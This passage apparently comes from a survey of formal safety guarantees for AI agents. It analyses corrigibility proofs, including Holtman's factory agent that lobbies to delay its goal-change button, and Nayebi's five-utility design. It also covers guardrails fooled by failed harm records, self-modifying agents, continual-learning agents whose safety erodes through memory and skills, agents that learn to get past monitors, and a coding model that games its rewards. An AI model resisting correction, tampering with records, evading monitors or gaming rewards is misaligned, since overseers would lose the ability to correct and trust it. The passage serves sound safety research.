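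Language models also accept far more inputs than anyone can check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would need about as many queries as there are texts in the worst case, since the model might fail on just one of them. A verifier that can read the weights may rule out failures on many texts at once, but the size of the network then makes verification difficult. The paper recommends proving claims only about sets of texts that have a simple formal description.

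The competition's benchmark for text avoids both problems by verifying only a small part of the system. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses that list to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks this small network on a box of inputs that contains the lists for many known rewordings of a sentence. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks as filters for larger systems. But the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which may turn a new rewording into a list outside the box, where the filter has no guarantee.

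## Fixed objectives: goals and safety rules that do not change

Even a verifier that could handle networks of any size would check them only against the specification it receives. Most of the theorems so far also assume that the objective stays fixed, which combines three assumptions:

- The specification is correct at the start.
- It stays correct as the world and its users change.
- The agent keeps pursuing it.

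A robot can fail because its specification is wrong or because it doesn't follow the specification. Suppose a robot follows its specification exactly and avoids every hole, but rams the charger. Its specification was wrong from the first day and is no more wrong a year later.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives an example of a specification that is correct at first and then goes out of date. An agent runs a factory that can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars at each step. It earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, because people prefer petrol cars. By the end of the sixth step, people have learned about the disadvantages of petrol cars and want no more of them. The factory and the reward have not changed, so a proof that the agent maximises its reward remains valid even though the agent is still building petrol cars.

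Holtman therefore gives people a button that changes the reward for each new petrol car to −2. But the agent can foresee the press and lobby against it. When it lobbies, it builds nine petrol cars in that step instead of ten, which lowers its reward by 2. Delaying the press by one step raises its reward by 10, because it can build petrol cars for one more step. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to delay the press. When one act of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, people never got to press the button during the 25-step run.

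### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people switch it off or change its goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out five conditions for this in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent's objective must:

1. make it shut down if somebody presses the shutdown button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent the press;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it;
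4. lead it to build only sub-agents and successors that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

The factory agent meets the first condition, since it switches to electric cars after the press, but its lobbying breaks the second. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a proposal to give an AI system the primary goal of being turned off, which conflicts with the third condition.

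Corrigibility is easy to achieve in a machine that cannot reach its own off switch, but harder in an agent that can build new tools or influence people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. A corrigible agent's specification doesn't have to stay correct forever, but people have to notice its errors and survive them. Holtman points out that they may not survive the discovery of a loophole.

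### Compensation for a changed goal

One way to stop the lobbying is to make both goals equally rewarding. In the simulation, the agent stopped lobbying when electric cars earned exactly 2 each after the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But someone has to find this balance before the agent starts. If people choose the new reward only when they press the button, the agent can lobby to influence that choice too.

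Holtman's corrigible agent calculates the balance itself, and receives a single payment at the moment of the press:

**payment = expected future reward under the old goal − expected future reward under the new goal**

Suppose the factory runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Petrol cars are then worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 in total and electric cars 100, so the payment is 100. The agent expects 200 from that point on whether or not people press the button, so it gains nothing by delaying them.

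The proof first shows that after the press, the payment is a constant that no later action can change, so the agent acts exactly as if it had only the new goal. Before the press, every future that includes a press has the same value as one without it, so the agent acts as if it had only the old goal. In the simulations, the agent no longer lobbied at any level of lobbying power shown.

This makes the agent a poor planner. In one run, it correctly predicted that the press would come after step 6, but still spent step 6 building a faster petrol line that it would never use. It also did not protect its ability to build electric cars. Holtman corrects this with a further penalty that applies whenever the agent could no longer achieve a minimum level of the new goal.

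### What a non-hostile universe excludes

Holtman proves corrigibility for "non-hostile" universes, in which the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact. The proof therefore assumes that the agent keeps its objective. It also assumes that neither the rewards nor the physics depends on which reward function is inside the agent. An improved version of the agent does not need the assumption about physics, but Holtman thinks some form of the main assumption is unavoidable.

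Two of Holtman's examples show why. In the first, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, and no design can make an agent corrigible in that universe. In the second, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the payment rule. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then goes back to lobbying. Holtman also tried a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, which raised the number of cars the cat must offer to 5,006. A very large penalty is also dangerous, because the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to alter its reward function.

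The proof also leaves out several more ordinary problems:

- The agent's sensors always work. Holtman sets aside the possibility that somebody builds an object that merely looks like a car to the sensor.
- Pressing or disabling the button has to cost the agent something. In the simulation, a 1% rise in one step's output was enough to make it do one or the other.
- The proof does not ensure that every sub-agent will stop. A sub-agent that makes only petrol engines could continue after the press, because the new goal penalises only complete cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they can control, but this is an expectation and not a theorem.

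Holtman's main agent has an exact model of its world. Holtman argues that the proof also applies to a learning agent whose predictions improve with experience, as long as those predictions are consistent enough to meet the proof's conditions. The guarantee therefore allows an agent to learn about the world, but it doesn't cover updates that alter the reward function. Holtman also reports a later finding that an agent can meet all these conditions and still lobby for other reasons.

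### Five utilities in order of weight

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach. Instead of making the agent indifferent to the button, the paper rewards it for waiting for permission. The agent has five separate utilities, and each has a weight:

| Utility | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off | 7 |
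| Switch access | 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as usable as it would otherwise be, down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if it leaves people's other options unaffected, down to −1 | 3 |
| Task | between −B and B | 1 |

The example weights satisfy the theorem's conditions if B is 1 and the caution penalty is always either 0 or −1. The one-step theorem covers a single-round game in which the agent and a human each see only part of the situation. The agent can act at once, shut itself off or ask for approval. If it asks, the human either approves the action or switches the agent off. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent asks for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth, minimises its side effects and only then maximises its task utility.

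The proof compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of acting without approval. With the example weights, an agent that waits gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, causes the maximum side effects and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is better whatever else happens. Similar comparisons show that telling the truth is better than lying and that a message without side effects is better than one with them.

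These comparisons require large gaps between the weights. If the smallest possible caution penalty is 0.01 instead of 1, caution has to weigh more than 200 times as much as the task.

Because the agent always asks, the outcome depends on the human's answer. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, so the result is −2 even though the agent is perfectly corrigible. To guarantee that the agent does more good than harm, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches it off whenever its action is worse than shutdown on the available information, and that shutdown is harmless on average.

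A second theorem covers a single round in which the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly. The probability of a failure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × error in the utilities),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. It is about 2.3 for the example weights, so if both errors are 0.01, the limit is about 12%. This is a usable bound, but the error in the utilities has to be that small in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training.

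### Testing the multi-step theorem

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to T rounds and to agents that create sub-agents. Every sub-agent inherits the same five utilities, but only because the theorem's definition of creating a sub-agent requires it.

In a game with several rounds, an action can also affect later rewards. The theorem therefore requires each of the three safety margins, by which waiting, truth and caution win in a single round, to be larger than

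ε₀ = 2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and B_max is an upper limit on the size of the reward in one round, equal to the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The quantity ε₀ is the most that one changed action could alter all later rewards.

Nayebi does not work out which discount factors satisfy this condition, but it follows from the definitions. Let α₄ be the weight of caution. The margin for caution is always less than α₄. The other three safety weights are larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires

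α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ),

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. The margins for truth and waiting tighten the limit. Together, the three conditions require the weight of deference to exceed 2ε₀ and each of the other three safety weights to exceed ε₀. B_max is then more than 5ε₀, and γ has to be below 1/11.

An agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead, since a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of its full value. Holtman's simulations use a discount factor of 0.9. The limit applies even if the agent has learned its utilities perfectly.

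The appendix to Nayebi's paper gives a much higher limit on γ, up to 1/3, and suggests clipping rewards to a narrower range for larger values. It gets 1/3 by raising only the weight on caution, but the other safety weights must stay above that weight, so they must rise too. Clipping doesn't help once γ reaches 1/2, because if rewards lie between −b and b, no margin can exceed 2b, and the later rewards could change by at least that much. The version published in February 2026 keeps the same condition.

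Within the permitted range, the bound on the probability of failure is still weak. It contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T − 1).

For five rounds, this would be 11,111 at a discount factor of 0.1, but the theorem requires a smaller discount factor, which raises it to more than 16,000. With the best possible weights and discount factor, the bound for five rounds is vacuous unless the combined error is below about one part in 2.4 million of B_max. For ten rounds, the error has to be below about one part in 800 billion.

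One of the theorem's two further parts concerns a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the agent. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter passes a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/2T). Since the meter can't go above 1, this upper bound is never lower than about 90% for five rounds (T = 5).

The other part guarantees a net benefit to people if the errors are small enough. The permitted error is proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest average task utility in any round without a failure. Task utility can never exceed B, so g − B is negative unless the agent achieves the maximum in every round, in which case it is zero. The guarantee therefore covers only an agent that always achieves the maximum and makes no errors. This problem arises because the proof allows for the possibility that shutting down at once would have been worth B in every round. The one-step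 version doesn't have this problem. With the example weights and an average task utility of 0.5, it permits a combined error of up to about 0.14.

This theorem guarantees very little about the five-utility design over many rounds, but these problems do not show that the design is unsafe. For an agent that considers only the present round, engineers could apply the one-step bound to each round and add up the results. At 12% per round, that gives a limit of about 58% for five rounds, which is poor but below 100%.

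Nayebi also proves a negative result about agents that maximise a single reward. No such agent can meet all five conditions for corrigibility in every environment that contains an off switch, disasters that its reward fails to penalise, and an action that permanently replaces its reward with a larger constant. The five-utility agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum, and Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the problem. But the multi-step proof also puts a cap on the reward in every round, which rules out an action that replaces the reward with something larger. One of the suggested caution penalties discourages changes to the agent's values, but such an action would replace that penalty along with everything else. Like Holtman's proof, this one takes for granted that the agent keeps its objective. (Nayebi's results on deciding whether a hacked agent is safe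 belong with claims about all agents.)

### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own policy might abandon its objective even without an accident or an attack. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that this ability is harmless in a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent judges every change by its present goal, so it has no reason to make a change that would serve that goal less well.

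Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the result fails for an agent that chooses slightly imperfect actions. At the start, its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one, counting all future rewards with a discount factor of γ. Suppose it switches to a policy that will lose an amount δ from step t onwards. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t − 1) × δ, and the agent may accept any loss up to ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

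ε/γ^(t − 1),

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have earned from then on.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10. The permitted loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to 0.1 by step 23, 1 by step 45 and 10 by step 67. At the discount factors that Nayebi's theorem allows, it grows at least elevenfold with every step, so an agent with the same ε could lose everything by the third step. The factor in Nayebi's bound grows for the same reason. A planning error that seems negligible when measured from the first round can include a complete failure in a later one.

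Other imperfections don't grow in this way. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. If instead its predictions are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Such an agent modifies itself only in ways that look good according to its slightly mistaken goal or beliefs, so later versions are no worse than the first. For an agent that can rewrite itself, small errors in choosing actions may therefore be more dangerous than small errors in its goal.

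This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that these changes have no direct effect on its surroundings or rewards, and that nobody can correct it. A working off switch or an external check on each change would break these assumptions. Tětek and colleagues see their result as a further argument for corrigibility research.

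How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people care that much less about later rewards, they lose only ε by their own standards. But engineers often use a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, people living at step 67 would bear a loss that counted for almost nothing in the agent's calculation at step 1.

### When the record of harm fails

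An agent can keep the same goal in words while the data gradually teach it another one. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for their guardrail, which learns what counts as harm from observations. It may consider two theories that agree about everything else:

- The harm signal is 1 when harm has occurred.
- The harm signal is 1 when the system has recorded harm.

As long as the recording system works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same no matter how much the agent observes.

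The data distinguish the theory about real harm from the theory about records only when the recording system fails, and then they favour the wrong one, the theory about records. Suppose a robot's fall sensor breaks. The robot falls into a hole and its position log shows this, but the harm signal stays at 0. If the theory about real harm gave this signal a probability of 1%, and the theory about records gave it a probability of nearly 100%, a single fall shifts the odds by a factor of about 100 towards records. If the two theories started out equally likely, four such falls shift the odds to 100 million to one. Even a guardrail that keeps every theory with a relative weight of at least 5 in 100 million then drops the theory about real harm, which is the one people meant.

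This doesn't contradict the theorem that the true theory's probability rarely falls far. In the theorem, the true theory is the one that generates the data, which come from the recording system. The guarantee therefore still holds for recorded harm, but people wanted protection from real harm.

An agent could also cause this failure deliberately. If some unusual state of the world stops the system from recording harm, an agent trying to get past the guardrail has a reason to bring that state about. Holtman's assumption that the sensors always work rules out the same danger.

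Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the guardrail is cautious enough, it will probably keep both theories for as long as the recording system works. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. This protection ends once the recording system fails for any reason. The guardrail can block an action that would break the sensor, but it can't stop the sensor from wearing out. Engineers then need a way to check for harm that doesn't depend on the same sensor.

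## Language-model agents that learn after release

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes text to the model, carries out its commands and stores its files. The agent may read email, search the web, and write and run programs, so nobody can list all its states and actions, whereas the robot on the slippery floor has only fifteen cells and four moves. Many such agents also keep changing after their developers have tested them, which makes the assumptions behind formal guarantees hard to satisfy.

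### Four kinds of change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent's policy by θ, which has four parts: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which the harness calls the model). After each task, a function f updates them:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. The model is only one part of θ, so an agent's policy can change every day while the model's weights stay frozen.

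In practice, agents change after release in four main ways:

- **Text in context.** Whatever the model reads during a session influences its next action, and the effect ends with the session. Every commercial language model adapts in this way.
- **Stored memory.** The harness saves notes and shows them to the model in later sessions. Anthropic offers this commercially. In May 2026 it added a research preview of "dreaming", which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises an agent's memories.
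- **New tools or skills.** The agent writes a program or a procedure and reuses it on later tasks. Hermes, an agent that Nous Research distributes publicly, has this built in, as Mao, Zhao and colleagues note in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026).
- **Updated weights.** Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' interactions and can release a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, every five hours. Systems in which a model writes its own training data are still research.

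Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that the weights of leading models stay frozen after release, and that chatbots seem to remember users because they look up notes in a separate database. Cursor's model comes closer to continual learning, but its weights are still fixed between checkpoints.

### What an evaluation before release covers

An evaluation tests one set of weights on a sample of texts. Reading new text doesn't change the weights, so the results stay valid, but only for texts like those in the sample.

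As an agent stores memories, its behavior moves away from the behavior sampled in testing. If testers start every test with an empty memory, their results describe the agent on its first day of use. After a month, each customer has a different agent, and the testers haven't tested any of them.

A new skill also gives the agent a new action. In an MDP, engineers would have to add that action to the transition function before they could prove anything about it. Tests run before the skill existed provide no direct evidence about its effects.

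After a weight update, the old results apply only to the old checkpoint. Running 3,000 trials on every Composer checkpoint, enough for the 0.1% bound if none fails, would require ten trials a minute. Automated tests could run that fast for short coding tasks. But if a task takes the agent a day, the next checkpoint will be out before the trials finish, even if they all run in parallel.

### A model that writes its own training data

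*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT in which a language model directs its own weight updates. In an inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit, and the system trains the model on that list. In an outer loop, the system tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again, and rewards the self-edit that led to the best answers.

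A model with about 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly at first, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its self-edits raised its accuracy to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with training text from the much larger GPT-4.1.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on grid puzzles. After the outer loop, 29 of its 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to the right answer, compared with 20% before. The attempts covered eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with suitable training.

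The value of a self-edit depends on the model's weights at the time. Zweiger and colleagues therefore note that the learning problem's state must include the weights, and that results from an earlier version of the model become outdated. Including the weights raises a problem similar to including the clock, because the model will hardly ever have the same weights twice. When they gave the model a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The reward covered only new knowledge, so it would not have protected safety training either.

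*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL lets the model choose training data and settings, but not the procedure that applies them. Because that part of the learner stays fixed, a theorem about it could in principle cover every self-edit.

### How experience affects safety

Shao and colleagues compared agents' safety before and after several kinds of change, and one of the largest drops came from memory alone. A coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of these requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

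The decline can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. A test at round 50 would have shown no sign of the problem.

One possible explanation for such results is that long prompts distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this. Their agents gathered experience from harmless tasks only, and then received harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

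| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference. Zhao and colleagues think records of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act and give it no examples of when not to. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also refused more harmless requests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

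Those agents became more willing to do harm on request. Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent will also do harm that its current user never requested. Each of their agents worked through nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks, saving skills along the way, and then received three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only those skills. For example, one user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and has the agent save it as the standard setup. Much later, a user in another session asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again.

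All 21 combinations of agent and learning method tested used the same underlying model. Every combination produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session. The average rate of harm in that session was 13.1%, but it fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced malicious ones. Most of the harm in this set-up therefore began with a malicious request.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give the example of a medical office assistant that stores notes about one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another. They asked assistants the same harmless questions at intervals as their memories grew, and counted violations that an assistant without memory did not commit. In two simulated offices, the rate reached 30–50% for memory systems that search widely through past notes, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that favours recent notes.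 They had chosen questions that caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates overestimate how often violations would occur in ordinary use. With randomly chosen questions, the rate also rose as memory grew, but was lower.

Repeating the same questions was necessary because the environment can change too. An assistant run on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron accumulated violations even without memory, as the emails became more sensitive before the company's collapse.

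*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with a copy that couldn't learn. In the main results, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, but a search procedure had looked for tests that only the learning agent would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests from that search, the learning agents failed 32% and the copies 24%. Only the learning agent failed on 514 candidates and only the copy failed on 242, so learning also prevented some failures. Even the full set of candidates is not a random sample of ordinary tasks.

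*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation of an agent lost 1% of its safety compliance, compliance would fall by about 40% over 50 generations. This assumes a steady rate of loss, but the measured declines were less regular. Zhao and colleagues' agents lost much of their safety early on, and the refund agent lost it almost at once.

### The argument that goals may change

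These experiments measure behaviour, but the forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent's goals may also change after release. Its argument has four main premises, some with more evidence than others.

The best-supported premise is that developers lose control over how the agent generalises. Before release, they can choose training tasks and remove those that reward bad behaviour. Afterwards, the agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward the wrong things. Composer, for example, learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even ordinary, harmless training datasets can weaken a model's safety training. These findings show that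 learning in use can produce behaviour that developers didn't want, but not that a model has acquired a new long-term goal.

The next premise is that agents will reflect on their goals and revise them. An agent may find that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, or face a situation in which human preferences are unclear. It may also change its beliefs about the world, for example if it values conscious welfare and then concludes that consciousness doesn't exist. Developers may encourage such reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. An agent with memory can then carry its conclusions into later sessions. The post supports this premise mainly with examples from human philosophy and acknowledges that other researchers disagree. There is little evidence yet that agents will use memory to revise their basic values.

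Goals may also spread between copies of an agent that share a memory. The post cites an argument by Alex Mallen that goals of gaining long-term influence would spread most easily, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can pass goals on through stored memory. The researchers had induced those goals with prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would develop such goals by themselves.

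The last premise is that safety training will no longer be the last step. The post draws three consequences from this:

- Evaluations before release become less informative, because testers can't easily simulate months of memories.
- Removing dangerous information from the training data achieves less, because the agent can learn it later.
- Monitoring becomes harder, partly because an agent that learns from its monitor's verdicts may learn to get past the monitor.

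The experiments on memory and skills support the first consequence. The other two are plausible but rest mostly on argument.

In the post's most worrying sequence, an agent picks up a bad goal while working, refines it through reflection and spreads it to other copies. The refinement step has the least evidence. According to the post, the danger is much greater if updates are unlimited and unreadable, and companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public. The post predicts open-source versions, however, and says companies might use such agents internally.

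### The case for letting agents learn

Continual learning also means that if an agent misbehaves in a new situation, developers can retrain it within hours instead of waiting for the next model. The post lists this as a benefit but expresses doubt about whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well. In Shao and colleagues' one test, a short round of safety training after a model had trained itself raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before the self-training.

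An advantage of storing memory as text is that people and monitoring programs can read and delete it. If the weights haven't changed, deleting every note and skill added since the evaluation restores the agent that the testers evaluated, although it doesn't undo any harm the agent caused in the meantime.

Checks on stored text work fairly well in experiments. Mao and colleagues built a system that reviews each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent reuses it. On one agent, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53% to 41%. A version with extra checks on usefulness kept completion at 52%, with harm at 5.3%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved text before the agent answers. It caught at least 97% of violations in the two simulated offices, though its overall scores imply that around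 half of its alarms were false.

A person can read a note and still miss the danger in it. In the medical example, the first patient's notes were accurate, and they did no harm until the second patient asked a question. Someone who checked each note on its own would have approved them all. Tools are a different problem because the harm may be inside a program that the agent calls. In Das and colleagues' SEABench tests, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to memory or instructions, but only 55% after changes to tools and skills.

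Updated weights are even harder to inspect. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model directly on users' replies and warns that the method can't by itself tell harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

### Which theorems apply

No known theorem gives a useful limit on the total harm that a language-model agent that learns after release might do over its working life. The closed-environment assumption fails first, before the agent has learned anything. Nobody has a world model that covers every email, web page and program the agent might encounter, or a precise specification of every privacy violation.

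A safety proof about a language-model agent with an empty memory would no longer apply once the agent saved its first note. Treating the memory as part of the model's input would keep the policy fixed, but the verifier would have to cover every memory the agent might accumulate, which is far beyond current tools. For agents that update their weights, developers could use a certified region of weights to approve some updates in advance, but existing regions cover small networks or a few layers of larger ones.

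Theorems that allow the policy to change have other difficulties. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail requires the true theory of harm to be among its hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues' agent, which asks for help, requires similar situations to carry similar risks. But two requests for the same medical record may differ only in who sent them, and only one may be legitimate.

Adaptive conformal inference comes closest to applying as it stands, because it assumes nothing about how the agent or its surroundings change. If a monitor can block any reply, and someone finds out after each reply whether it leaked private data, the method could adjust the monitor so that at most about 1% of replies leak data in the long run. A service that sends a million replies a day could still average 10,000 leaks a day, and all of them could involve the most sensitive records.

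## Claims about all agents and all environments

Nobody has proved a useful limit on the harm that a learning language-model agent can do, but that doesn't show that such a proof is impossible. Some papers seem to show that it is, such as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026). Other papers claim in equally general terms that a method keeps agents safe.

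These are universal claims, meaning claims about every agent or every environment. People make two opposite mistakes with them. One is to announce that a method makes agents safe when the proof covers one class of agents and environments. The other is to announce that nobody can prove an agent safe when the proof concerns a procedure that would have to work for every possible program. The second mistake swaps the order of two phrases:

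- No procedure gives the right answer for every agent.
- There is an agent for which no procedure gives the right answer.

The first sentence is a theorem. The second is false because, for any single agent, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. Finding out which one is right may be very hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

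### From the halting problem to harm

The theorem goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and makes H's output wrong, by running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever".

Nayebi uses this halting problem to show that no verifier can classify every agent correctly. Let EVERBAD be the set of agent-environment pairs in which the agent has a nonzero probability of ever violating corrigibility. Suppose a verifier V correctly decides, for every pair, whether it belongs to this set.

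1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P internally, does nothing else in the meantime, and takes a forbidden action if P stops.
3. Put this agent in an environment where nothing happens.
4. Ask V about the pair. The agent misbehaves if and only if P stops, so V's answer also settles whether P stops.

V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so V can't exist. The argument works for any action that an agent can either take or avoid.

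Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) had already used the same construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their program runs an arbitrary program and, if that program stops, runs a second one that harms humans. They also assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, must be able to run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, where containing it means blocking it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

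A program's safety can also depend on an open question in mathematics. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every practical test run looks harmless. Certifying the program as safe, however, would mean proving the conjecture.

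In this example, if the program ever opens the safe, a record of the run proves the violation, but no record of a finite run can prove that the program will never open it. Pérez-Acle shows that some rules are even harder to check. For the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that obeys it, or violation for every program that breaks it, because a missing answer may just be late.

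### Verifiers with oracles

Nayebi extends the result to verifiers that can use an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question in some class, possibly including questions that no program can answer. Pérez-Acle notes that an oracle for the halting problem would be enough to check a rule such as "never open the safe" for every ordinary program. But if the agents can use the oracle too, it can't always determine whether a program that uses it will stop. The same four steps then show that no verifier with this oracle is right about every agent with this oracle. The result also holds for more powerful oracles, if the agents can use them too.

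From this, Nayebi concludes that no finite-power oversight protocol can certify safety for all time. One such protocol is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. The oracle result adds little here. Nayebi classes debate transcripts as something an ordinary program can always check, so an oracle for checking them gives a verifier no extra power. The result also leaves open what a verifier could do with a stronger oracle than the agents it judges have.

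### Incompleteness and complicated data

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. In Hasan's paper, x describes a single decision: what a system observed, what it did and which policy it had to follow.

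The theorem is that, once n is large enough, a sound verifier can't prove any statement of the form

**x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.**

Suppose a verifier could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search all possible proofs in order for the first one that proves such a statement for this n, and print the x it mentions. The program needs only the verifier's rules, a short search procedure and the number n, which takes about 20 bits. If the rules and the procedure take 10,000 bits, a program of little more than 10,000 bits prints an x that supposedly needs more than a million.

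Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out only proofs that a decision both complies and exceeds that complexity, and the verifier may be unable to prove only the complexity. Suppose the policy limits a robot to 10 km/h, and x consists of a gigabyte of noisy camera footage and the decision to drive at 5 km/h. The verifier can prove that the decision complies by comparing two numbers. It can't prove that the footage is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require that proof.

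Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision so that the verifier doesn't have to search for one. But this wouldn't get around the supposed limit. By Hasan's definition, a verifier can certify a decision if a proof of compliance exists in its formal system, so if it can't certify the decision, there is no such proof to attach.

### Why one agent can still have a proof

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, replies to Alfonseca and colleagues that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and can write programs to be easier to verify. It draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

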